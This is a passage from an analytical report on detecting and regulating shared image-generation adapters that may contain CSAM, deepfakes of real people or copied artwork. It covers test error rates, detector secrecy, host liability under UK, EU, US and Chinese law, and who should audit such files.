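| Metadata | Weak | Moderate if captions name X, but the uploader can edit them | Strong if the page advertises X | Shows an omission, not the reason for it |
| Weights | Indirect | Moderate, depending on the error rate | Weak | None |
| Activations | Indirect | Moderate, depending on the error rate | Weak | None |
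| Generated images | Strong for the setup tested | Weak, unless they are near-copies of known pictures | Weak | None |
| Training data | Moderate | Strong if it demonstrably belongs to this file | Moderate if X is the main subject | None without the public page |

To show that a maker hid something, an auditor needs at least two kinds of evidence, one of what the adapter contains and another of what the maker knew and disclosed.

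### Proving that someone used a particular picture

An artist who accuses a maker of using a painting has to show that the test would rarely accuse someone who had not used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for large commercial models nobody can show this. The relevant false positive rate is

FPR = Pr(the test flags picture x, given a model trained without x)

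To measure the test's false positive rate for a painting, the artist would have to train the model many times without that painting, which is far too expensive and requires knowing the rest of the training set. Researchers usually run the test on other pictures that the model has certainly not seen. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose half of all models trained without the painting fit it well anyway, while no model fits the comparison pictures well. The estimated false positive rate would be 0%, but the real rate for this painting is 50%.

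Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also often flag pictures that resemble a training picture but were not used. They describe an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused company discrediting it by running it on lookalikes. The staff-portrait experiment described earlier had the same weakness, since its classifier could recognise a university's portraits but could not tell which ones were in the training set.

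Adapters are easier to test because training one can take only minutes. An examiner could train dozens, some with the disputed painting and some without, and compare them, but would need the maker's other images and settings.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: a randomly chosen mark, a watermark, and a near-copy extracted from the model. For example, an artist could prepare 1,000 slightly different versions of a painting and publish one at random. If the adapter fits the published version better than the other 999, the probability of a coincidence is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the artist accepts any of the top k places among N versions,

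FPR ≤ k / N

This holds only if the choice was random and had no influence on a model trained without the painting. It cannot help with work already online, and a mark too faint for the model to learn would prove nothing.

### When harmful adapters are rare

Suppose a host screens 100,000 uploads, of which 10 are harmful, with a test that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The number of false flags is

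99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The host now has about 1,010 flagged adapters, and only 10 of them, or 1%, are harmful. In general, if π is the share of harmful uploads, s the share of them that the test catches, and f the false positive rate,

share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In this example, a flagged uploader has a 99% chance of being innocent, even though the false positive rate is 1%. The two figures are easy to confuse.

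The same test is much more useful on adapters that someone already has good reason to suspect. If 50 of 100 adapters reported to the host are harmful, the test will flag all 50 and, on average, 0.5 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags will be correct.

Routine screening needs a very low false positive rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue that researchers should judge membership tests by how many training images they find at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, not by average accuracy. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. Even at 0.1%, the host in this example would get about 100 false flags for its 10 correct ones. Services that look for near-copies of known abuse images also risk getting more false flags than correct ones. According to *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), they set their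 systems to very high precision, meaning that almost all matches are correct, partly to limit human review and intrusion into users' privacy.

### What a second test adds

The host could require two tests to agree. If the second test also catches every harmful adapter and has a 1% false positive rate, the result depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between their false flags, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. For two tests with the same false positive rate f, the chance that both flag a harmless adapter is

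f² + ρf(1 − f)

| Correlation between false flags | Harmless adapters flagged by both | Harmful adapters flagged by both | Share of joint flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 109 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

A correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the joint false flags by eleven. Two classifiers trained on the same examples could easily have errors this correlated. For instance, both might wrongly flag an adapter that a parent made of their own child, because their training examples included nothing like it.

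Africa and colleagues concluded that weights and activations carry "partly independent signal", because combining the two improved their results. This is encouraging, but they measured how well the combination sorts harmless adapters by subject. A host would need to know how often both methods wrongly flag the same adapter as CSAM.

Requiring two tests to agree also means missing more harmful adapters. If each test catches 90% of them and the tests' misses are unrelated, only 81% will be caught by both. Human reviewers can act as a second test, but only if they judge the evidence independently, because a reviewer who assumes the software is right will repeat its errors.

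### When a test makes no mistakes

Gaussian probing missed none of the CSAM adapters in its published tests, but the samples were small. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 18 Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 SDXL and 74 FLUX.1-dev adapters, this gives the upper limits of 15%, 8% and 4% mentioned earlier. For large samples, the limit is close to 3/n. The age classifier confidently misjudged none of 627 harmless adapters, so its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/627, or 0.5%.

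A false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 500 false flags in 100,000 uploads. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, or 10 in 100,000, researchers would have to test about 30,000 harmless adapters without a single false flag.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the uploads a host will receive. Suppose the 18 adapters came from only five makers, and a test that catches one of a maker's adapters always catches the others. The sample would then contain five independent cases, and the upper limit would rise from 15% to 45%. The published study does not reveal where its CSAM adapters came from, so outsiders cannot check either assumption.

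### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A clean result can seem more informative than it is because most uploads are harmless. In the example with 10 harmful adapters among 100,000, a test that misses 15% of them would leave one or two among roughly 99,000 clean results. A host could correctly say that any one of those adapters is very likely harmless, but it could have said almost the same before running the test.

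The miss rate matters more when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose again that 50 of 100 reported adapters are harmful. The test misses 7.5 of them on average and correctly clears 49.5 of the harmless ones, so about 13% of the adapters with a clean result are harmful. If the test cannot detect the content at all, it will flag harmful and harmless adapters at the same rate, and an adapter with a clean result will still have a 50% chance of being harmful.

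A test can miss content that nobody designed it to recognise. PAIA checks only for the person or character an auditor names. SCOPE looks for one main subject, and Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing "is not evidence that an adapter is benign". They tested SCOPE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which together account for 22.5% of the adapters with a known base model in the UK AI Security Institute's sample.

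Missing coverage reduces the overall detection rate directly. If a tool can examine 22.5% of uploads and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them, it will catch

0.225 × 0.90 ≈ 20%

of all harmful uploads, assuming that they are spread evenly across base models. Uploaders who know about the gap can choose a base model outside it. A host should therefore record the other 77.5% as "not examined" instead of counting them as clean.

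### Harm from combined adapters

Even a perfect test of individual files would miss harm that arises only when someone combines them. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that an adapter's capability depends on how people use it, not on the adapter alone. Their classifier is therefore designed to detect only direct training on the harmful content.

Testing every combination is not realistic. A catalogue of 100,000 adapters contains about five billion pairs:

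100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

At one second per pair, the tests would take about 158 years on one machine, and users often load three or more adapters together. A host could still test new uploads with a short list of combinations its users are known to make.

However, it would be difficult to decide what to do with the results, because almost any good adapter of a real person's face can contribute to a sexual image when someone combines it with a pornographic model. If that capability were enough for a violation, the host would have to remove every such adapter, including one that a person made of themselves. A host may decide to ban them all because the risk is too high, but that would be a rule about a type of adapter, not a finding that a particular maker did something wrong.

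### Should the detector be secret?

If a host publishes its detector, uploaders can alter an adapter until it passes. If the host keeps everything secret, uploaders whose adapters are wrongly flagged cannot find the mistake, and outside researchers cannot check how often this happens.

Both research teams working on CSAM adapters published their methods but favor keeping some weaknesses private. Africa and colleagues withheld some evasion techniques, and Suriyakumar and colleagues want new weaknesses to stay undisclosed until users of their system have received a fix.

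Detection of known abuse images has a longer history of secrecy. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) notes that the details of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching system, are secret to prevent evasion, and that this also rules out independent audits. Facebook released the code of its matching algorithms. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* describes current matching systems as widely vulnerable to attack, although its authors knew of no real-world attack in more than a decade of use. Secrecy may have helped prevent attacks, or offenders may have found it easier to use other services.

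Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that disclosing how an algorithm works helps people cheat in fewer cases than companies and governments tend to claim. The risk depends on how closely the measured signs track what the decision is about, how easily people can change those signs, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. By these criteria, a detector that relies on the size of an adapter's weight changes is easy to cheat, because a maker can alter the size without losing the content. A detector that recognises the learned subject should be harder to cheat, since removing the sign may also damage the subject.

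Cofone and Strandburg's argument is weaker for adapters than for, say, credit scores. They observe that people can rarely falsify the data about themselves directly and usually have to change their behaviour. An uploader, however, controls every number in the file. Secrecy is also an incomplete defence, because an uploader who learns immediately whether a file passed can keep submitting altered versions.

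Disclosure can be partial, as Cofone and Strandburg also stress. A host could publish what its detector looks for, its error rates and the sample sizes behind them, while keeping the classifier and its thresholds secret. Publishing which base models the detector covers is riskier. Kale and colleagues describe a similar problem with model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models: information about safeguards helps honest users choose a safe model, but also helps offenders find an unprotected one.

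Independent audits can provide some accountability without publication. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation, keeps a confidential list of hashes of known CSAM. It hired the content-moderation company Concentrix (2024) to check the whole list. Nine moderators worked at a secure NCMEC site for about eight weeks, and each of the 538,922 images and videos received two independent reviews. They found 59 exceptions, about one in 9,100:

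- 50 did not meet the federal legal definition.
- Five were drawings or animations that did not meet it either.
- Two were damaged videos.
- Two showed people who could have been either children or adults.

NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 within five business days. The audit is good evidence that the list was accurate, but it did not test how often software wrongly matches an innocent picture to one on the list. An adapter detector would be harder to audit, because reviewers cannot lawfully generate CSAM to check whether a flag is correct. Auditors would instead need adapters whose training content an authorised organisation has already confirmed.

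Cryptography may also help. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) develops ways for the public to verify a system that compares users' content with a secret list of known CSAM. More simply, a host could publish a hash of its detector each time the detector changes. If an uploader disputed a flag, an independent examiner could use the hash to confirm that the host had shown them the version that produced it.

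### Review, reasons and appeal

The error rates justify human review of flags. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, the 1,010 flags in the screening example would take about 168 hours, roughly a month of work for one person. That is a small burden compared with wrongly accusing 1,000 people. Qiu and colleagues intend SCOPE's results to support an investigation, not to trigger enforcement on their own. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering without clear policies and human oversight could become censorship.

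An uploader can contest a flag only if the host explains it. A useful explanation would state which of the four claims the host is making, what kind of test it used and how often that test is wrong. If the content is lawful to generate, the host can also show the pictures and the prompts that produced them. The uploader might reply that the base model makes the same pictures without the adapter, or that the person depicted gave consent.

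For CSAM, there are strong reasons to limit this process. Leaving the file online during a long review could let more people download it. A detailed explanation could help an offender evade the detector or prompt them to destroy evidence. Reviewers cannot generate pictures to check the flag. Kale and colleagues also note that exposure to such material can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder.

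These reasons justify blocking a flagged file immediately and saying little about how the detector works, but they do not make the flag more accurate. With the error rates in the screening example, a host that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse about 100 uploaders for each one it correctly identified. It could instead keep the file offline while an authorised organisation examines it, and accuse the uploader only if there is further evidence.

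An uploader could still defend themselves without anyone generating illegal images. If they kept their training images and settings, and the images are harmless, an examiner could lawfully repeat the training and compare the new adapter with the flagged one. A close match would be strong evidence that the flag was wrong. Missing records would not be evidence of guilt, because many hobbyists have no reason to keep them.

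## What does the law require of uploaders, hosts and auditors?

Most of the laws that apply to shared adapters were written to deal with images. They punish people who make or publish an illegal image and require hosts to remove it once they know about it, but many do not mention files that can generate such an image. A host may therefore have a clear duty to remove illegal sample pictures from an adapter's page, but not to remove the adapter itself.

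### Model files in UK law

The UK has legislated against the files themselves. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains one offence about tools for making child sexual abuse (CSA) images and another about tools for making "purported intimate images" (fake nude or sexual pictures of a person). The table lists two other rules in the Act that affect hosts.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Knowledge or intent | Reaches model files? | Maximum sentence | In force? |
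|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA image-generators | Makers, suppliers and possessors | Suppliers and possessors must prove they had no cause to suspect | Yes | 5 years | Not in summer 2026 |
| Intimate image generators | Makers and suppliers | What a reasonable person would conclude | Yes | 3 years | Since 29 June 2026 |
| Facilitating child abuse online | People who run, moderate or help to maintain a service | Intention to facilitate abuse | Only through the service | 10 years | Not in summer 2026 |
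| Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | Services where users share content | A report from the person shown or their representative | No, only images | None directly | Since 29 June 2026 |

The first offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a "thing" for creating CSA images or for helping to create them. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", and the last of these describes an adapter well. The reference to helping also matters, because an adapter can't produce anything without its base model.

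In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence covers drawings as well as realistic images. In Scotland, it covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, so it would not cover an adapter made for drawn abuse images.

To fall within the offence, a thing must be made or adapted "for use for" creating CSA images, so the ability to produce CSAM does not appear to be enough. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers whose models others misuse. An ordinary pornography adapter would probably fall outside the offence even if someone could combine it with an adapter of a child's face, unless its maker intended that use. If a test showed that a file can produce CSAM, the maker's purpose would still have to be proved.

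The law still has a gap for general-purpose models. An amendment recorded in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers sought to make providers of generative AI services assess the risk of their services being used to create child sexual abuse images.

Making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in the UK, but the factsheet stated in May 2026 that the fine-tuned models were not. The factsheet cites an anonymous web page with links to models depicting 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks CSAM online, found the page.

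### What a UK uploader or host has to know

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, people accused of possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who downloads an adapter described as a watercolour style would have a good defence if it turned out to contain CSAM, but the defence would be much weaker for someone who copies hundreds of files from an archive known for abuse material. The person who made the adapter cannot use this defence.

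Under the commencement rules in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence takes effect only when ministers appoint a date, and Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates. In summer 2026, the official text still marked the offence as not in force. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* summarised a Ministry of Justice notice that several other offences in the Act had started. The summary does not mention this one, but it could have been announced separately. Anyone relying on the offence or its defences would need to check for newer commencement regulations.

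The offence of making or supplying intimate image generators already applies. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the maker or supplier meant the tool for this use, whatever the maker claims. The adapter called "Nudify XL: Better Bodies" would be an easy case. An adapter of an actress titled "Test model" would be harder, but a court could consider, for example, that its uploader had advertised it on a forum for sexual deepfakes.

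A maker has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. An online service can check prompts and block users, but it is hard to see what steps would achieve the same for a file that anyone can download and run at home, so its maker might have to avoid releasing it. Possessing such a tool is not an offence under this provision. The police received guidance on the provision in October 2026, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

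Hosts are exempt from both offences for a file that a user uploads if they did not know what it was when they received it, and promptly remove it or block access once they do know. The exemption uses the word "know", whereas the defence for other suppliers also requires that they had no cause to suspect. A host that had reason to suspect what a file was, but did not know, therefore seems to keep its exemption.

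However, the exemption covers only storing a user's file. Some hosts also run uploaded adapters on their own servers and sell the resulting pictures, and they may need one of the stricter defences for that part of their business. The two offences also extend to acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies, but that extension does not cover a foreign company acting in its own country.

The 48-hour rule would help an actress remove sexual sample images from an adapter's page. If she or her representative reports an image, the host must take it down along with any copies it has identified, including ones that are substantially the same. The host can refuse if it believes the image is not intimate or the report does not come from her. The rule covers the illegal sharing of intimate photographs and films, so it gives her no right to have the adapter removed.

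The offence of facilitating child abuse online has a much higher threshold for liability. According to the factsheet, a provider is not criminally responsible for this offence if offenders use its service without the provider's knowledge or intention.

### When a test is itself a crime

An auditor in the UK can break the law even when testing an adapter that generates images of an adult. The new offences, which include creating a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, began to apply on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*. An auditor who generates a nude picture of an actress to show that an adapter can produce one may commit an offence. If the actress herself complained about the adapter, the auditor can ask for her consent first, but a moderator checking an unlabelled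 file doesn't know whom to ask.

Consent cannot make it lawful to generate CSAM. A speaker in the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) said that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images during their work. The Act therefore allows the Secretary of State to authorise testers and give them defences to listed offences. Writing for the government, Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025) that the power covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM.

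According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the government wanted technology companies and child-safety charities to be able to test models before release. The Act's wording is broader and includes investigating whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would cover an adapter that a stranger has already uploaded.

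The power has existed since 29 June 2026, but nobody is authorised under it until the Secretary of State makes regulations and then authorises particular testers. According to the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and create fines for breaking the conditions. The government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

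An auditor without an authorisation can avoid the offence of making illegal images by using a method that produces none, such as a weight-space screen. But once the CSA image-generator offence takes effect, possessing a CSAM adapter will be illegal even if nobody runs it. The Act provides a defence, not limited to the police, for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A host that isolates a flagged file to screen it or hand it to investigators could use this defence, but would have to prove that this was its purpose. Records of who accessed the file and why would help prove it.

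### The European Union's rules for hosts

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, sets out what hosts must do about content that other EU or national laws prohibit. Its definition of illegal content covers any kind of information, so it can apply to an adapter as well as a picture, but only if another law makes that adapter illegal.

A host is not liable for a user's file if it has no actual knowledge that the file is illegal and removes it quickly after finding out. If someone sues for damages, the host also loses this protection once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Hosts must give people a way to report files. A report counts as knowledge if it would allow a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

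Whether a report gives the host knowledge therefore depends on the evidence in it. Suppose a national law prohibits tools for making sexual deepfakes. A report of an adapter advertised as producing pornography of a named actress would probably give the host knowledge. A report that PAIA had detected her face might not, because it would show at most that the adapter depicts her.

The Act forbids authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor everything users upload or to actively search for illegal activity. A host that investigates voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection merely for doing so.

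Hosts that remove a file or restrict its visibility must give the uploader a specific explanation, including the legal rule or contract term they relied on and whether they used automated tools. Online platforms other than small businesses must also let uploaders complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and can't leave the outcome of a complaint entirely to software. If a classifier on such a platform wrongly flagged an adapter as depicting a celebrity, the uploader would have a right to human involvement in the appeal.

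### Is an adapter's maker an AI provider?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the companies that supply AI systems and general-purpose models. Its transparency rules require providers of image generators to mark the output as artificial in a way software can detect. People who use such systems professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the pictures are artificial. These rules concern what the model produces, so they would not force an uploader to disclose that a watercolour adapter can also produce an actress's face.

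The Act has separate documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original amount, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

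*Deepfakes on Demand* put the time needed to make an adapter of a real person at 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Even if the card performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is generous for such hardware, the total would be

900 s × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about one 37,000th of the fallback threshold. The maker would have to run the card for about a year to reach it. The guidelines therefore exclude almost all hobby adapters, however harmful. This is reasonable for a rule about documenting large models, but the rule does nothing about undisclosed content.

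A ban could apply to harmful adapters more directly. In early 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both supported adding AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban's effect on adapters depends on how the final text treats components. Under the AI Act, a model is part of a system, which also needs other components, such as a user interface. A ban on placing certain systems on the market might therefore cover a nudification website but not the adapter it uses.

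In June 2025, the European Parliament also voted for a draft directive that would criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. That wording is closer to the UK offence because it depends on the system's purpose rather than on how much computing power someone used.

### The United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

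The law covers visual depictions, not the tools that make them. Someone who uploads an adapter alongside explicit pictures of an actress could commit a crime by publishing the pictures, and the host would have to remove them if she asked. If the uploader replaced the pictures with one of a landscape, she could no longer use this law to have anything removed from the page, even though the adapter would be the same.

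US federal law on CSAM covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate law prohibits obscene images of child abuse, including drawings. Kale and colleagues explained that good intentions do not make it lawful for a host or researcher to generate CSAM as a test. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn has argued for a safe harbour that would protect AI developers who test their models in good faith.

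*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the October 2026 ruling in *United States v. Anderegg*. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit found that the Constitution protects private possession of AI-generated CSAM at home if the images depict no real person and never leave the house. Judge John Z. Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit the 1969 and 2002 precedents that led to this result. Gullon-Scott argues that UK law has no comparable protection.

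The ruling gives little protection to auditors at a company or charity, because they are not working at home for private purposes. They also cannot know in advance that an adapter trained on photographs of abuse will produce only images of children who do not exist. Hosts have even less protection under the ruling, since their business is distributing files to other people.

It is less clear whether the adapter itself can count as illegal material. The US federal definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that software can convert into a picture. A prosecutor could argue that this covers an adapter trained on CSAM, especially if someone could extract near-copies of the training images from it. The defence could answer that the file becomes a picture only when combined with a base model, a prompt and random noise. British law defines stored images similarly, yet the UK government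 thought a new offence was needed to cover models.

Federal law requires online providers to report CSAM to NCMEC once they have actual knowledge of it, but does not require them to search for it. Another law, Section 230, protects hosts from many civil claims about what their users post, but not from federal criminal charges.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

In two copyright decisions from November 2025, courts disagreed on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. If they do, an artist whose images were used to train an adapter could object to its distribution without waiting for someone to generate an infringing picture.

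In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a file could be an infringing copy, but she found that the model's weights did not store the photographs and never had. Distributing the model in the UK therefore did not infringe Getty's copyright on this ground. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty, a picture agency, had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that training took place in the UK.

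In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs, and that this was a form of copying even though the weights store the lyrics only as numerical values. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had shown that the models could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and could appeal.

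The decisions concern different laws and different evidence. Getty's case rested on an enormous collection of photographs, and the court found that the model did not store them. GEMA could point to particular texts that the model reproduced almost word for word. An adapter trained on ten paintings could resemble either case. Wu and colleagues tried to extract training images from LoRAs and got strict matches for at most 4% of the images. An artist could use the Munich court's reasoning for the images that matched, but the same test would give no direct evidence that the adapter stored copies of the rest.

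Neither case makes it illegal to imitate a style. Copyright generally protects particular works, not an artist's manner of painting, so a reliable test for style, which StyleAuditor aims to be, would not by itself establish infringement. It could still help show that an uploader's description was false.

### Does a host that never looks know?

The case closest to an adapter host's situation comes from China. A company with rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued a platform that let users upload pictures, train LoRAs on them and share the results. Some users had made LoRAs of the character. In 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not infringed copyright directly but had helped its users do so, and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,000). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision.

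The platform lost because it should have known about the infringement. Ultraman was famous, the platform displayed the infringing pictures and LoRAs where it could easily have noticed them, and it made money from the service without taking adequate precautions. By this reasoning, a host can be liable for openly labelled files that it chose not to read. The case gives much less guidance on files with uninformative labels, such as "Test model".

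In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a host loses its protection from damages if it knew facts that should have led a diligent business to realise an offer was illegal. Those facts can come from the host's own investigations. A host can also lose the protection by actively promoting particular offers, which could matter for one that recommends popular adapters on its home page.

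A more recent decision from the same court may go further for adapters of real people. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), someone posted a false advertisement claiming that a woman offered sexual services. The court ruled that the website's operator shared responsibility for her personal data under data protection law, and should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked the advertiser's identity before publishing them. The operator could not rely on the protection for hosts to avoid this duty. A page that offers a sexual adapter of a named woman is similar in some ways. It is less clear whether the ruling would apply if the page did not name her and the only information about her was in the weights.

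In US criminal law, people can also be treated as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out. Under the Supreme Court's test for this "wilful blindness", the person must both have believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A host that receives repeated warnings about one uploader and tells its staff not to open the files might meet this test, but a host that has never installed a detector probably would not.

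These rules can discourage a host from screening. Suppose a host runs the weight-space screen from the earlier example, where only ten of the 1,010 flags are correct. It doesn't know that any particular flagged file is illegal, but it now has a reason to examine each one, and a court may ask why if it leaves them all online. A competitor that hosts the same ten harmful files but never ran the screen has a simpler defence. The EU's protection for voluntary investigations reduces this disadvantage, but it doesn't specify how much a host must do about a flag that is probably wrong.

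It is easier to assess what a host knows when someone outside has given it specific information. Before 404 Media identified the more than 5,000 banned models on Hugging Face, the company could plausibly say that it did not know whom they depicted. A list of the files with their hashes would give it knowledge of those exact copies, at least where the law prohibits them. To find an altered copy, the host would have to examine the weights. Neither the EU's nor the UK's protection for hosts states when a host that could easily do this should be treated as having had reason to know.

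## Who should audit shared models?

Most rules on illegal content take effect once a host knows what a file contains, but few specify who has to find out. The table compares seven possible auditors.

| Candidate | Access to the file | Permission to test for illegal content | Skill and cost | Reason to look | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Full, including the training images | None | Can describe the images cheaply | Weak, and none for someone hiding content | The host, and courts if identifiable |
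| Host | Every upload, before publication | Limited | Varies; expensive for a small host | Mixed, since popular files bring visitors | Regulators, users and payment companies |
| Base-model developer | Public files only | Limited | High skill; can build one detector per base model | Reputation | Almost nobody once the weights are public |
| Authorised child-safety body | Files that others send | Widest, but varies by country | Expert in abuse material, less so in models | Strong for CSAM, none for copied art | Authorities and funders |
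| Regulator | Can demand it where the law allows | Depends on its legal powers | Often has to hire experts | Public duty, with competing priorities | Courts and parliament |
| Independent researchers | Public files only | Usually none | High skill, small budgets | Publication, which rewards finding faults | Other researchers and the public |
| Person depicted or rights-holder | Public files, if they can find them | None | Usually need help | Very strong | Courts, if they make false claims |

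The host is the best choice for the first check because it receives every file before the public does. But a host that profits from demand for models of real people has a reason not to look closely, so someone outside needs to check its work. Before Civitai banned such models, it let users offer rewards for the best model of a particular person, in a virtual currency that people could buy with real money. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one request for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

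Other possible auditors know things the host can't learn from the model file. The uploader knows which images the model was trained on. The person depicted knows whether they consented, which no test of the weights or pictures can reveal.

Each base model needs its own detector, and the model's developer could save hosts a lot of repeated work by publishing one with the model. Few developers have a strong reason to do this, because those who release their weights usually have no further dealings with the people who adapt them.

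### What hosts do now

Payment companies forced Civitai's biggest rule changes in 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Civitai also stopped content featuring real people from earning money and made that content harder to find. It still lost its card processor. From 23 May, users could no longer start new memberships or buy the currency they spent on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

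The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, both celebrities and private individuals, whatever the context or age rating (*Policy Update*, 2025). Civitai said it needed to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners.

Payment pressure worked quickly, but it is a poor way to decide what people may share. Uploaders have no contract with the host's payment company, so they have nowhere to appeal its demands. Payment companies can also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media had earlier reported that Stripe was doing business with Civitai even though Stripe's published policy excluded "adult content and services". The ban that resulted from the pressure was also so broad that, read literally, it covers a model that someone made of their own face.

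Hugging Face's rules rely more on consent, according to its *Announcing our new Community Policy*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, says in its summary *Hugging Face Content Policy* that uploaders must take steps before publishing to reduce the risk that others will use their files to make harmful material. The policy text it quotes prohibits any sexual content involving minors, sexual content created "without explicit consent", and content that violates another person's privacy. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain by email.

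According to ConductAtlas, the site also has a "not for all audiences" tag, which restricts access to models unsuitable for general viewing. Visitors can learn from the tag that a model may produce sexual images, but not whose face it reproduces. A consent rule is also hard to apply to an unlabelled file.

Enforcement depends heavily on reports from other people. Hugging Face introduced a button for reporting models, datasets and discussions that break its rules. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that models are unusually hard to moderate because they change quickly and can produce increasingly varied content. In July 2025, the publication Transformer asked whether Hugging Face looked for deepfake models itself or waited for others to report them. The company's head of communications, who had already said that the team was always working to identify prohibited content and had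 invited reports, did not answer.

Hugging Face's decisions about which models to remove can be hard to explain even when a model's label is clear. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company removed a language model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Several other models that advertised the same purpose stayed online, and the company did not explain the difference.

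Other companies also judge tools partly by how their makers present them. In *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub prohibits projects that are designed to create sexual images without consent or that encourage people to do so, and it considers both how a project is configured and how it is marketed. Apple and Google have begun to remove phone apps marketed for undressing people. But in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited face-swapping apps with both ordinary and abusive uses and concluded that most were unsafe.

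Rules based on marketing are easy to enforce and catch the most open abuse, but they also give uploaders a reason to say less about their models. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED in July 2026 that Hugging Face still had dozens of models labeled with real people's names. The models' sample pictures were suggestive but not explicit, and he suspected that uploaders had learned what might attract moderators' attention.

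### An outside audit of Hugging Face

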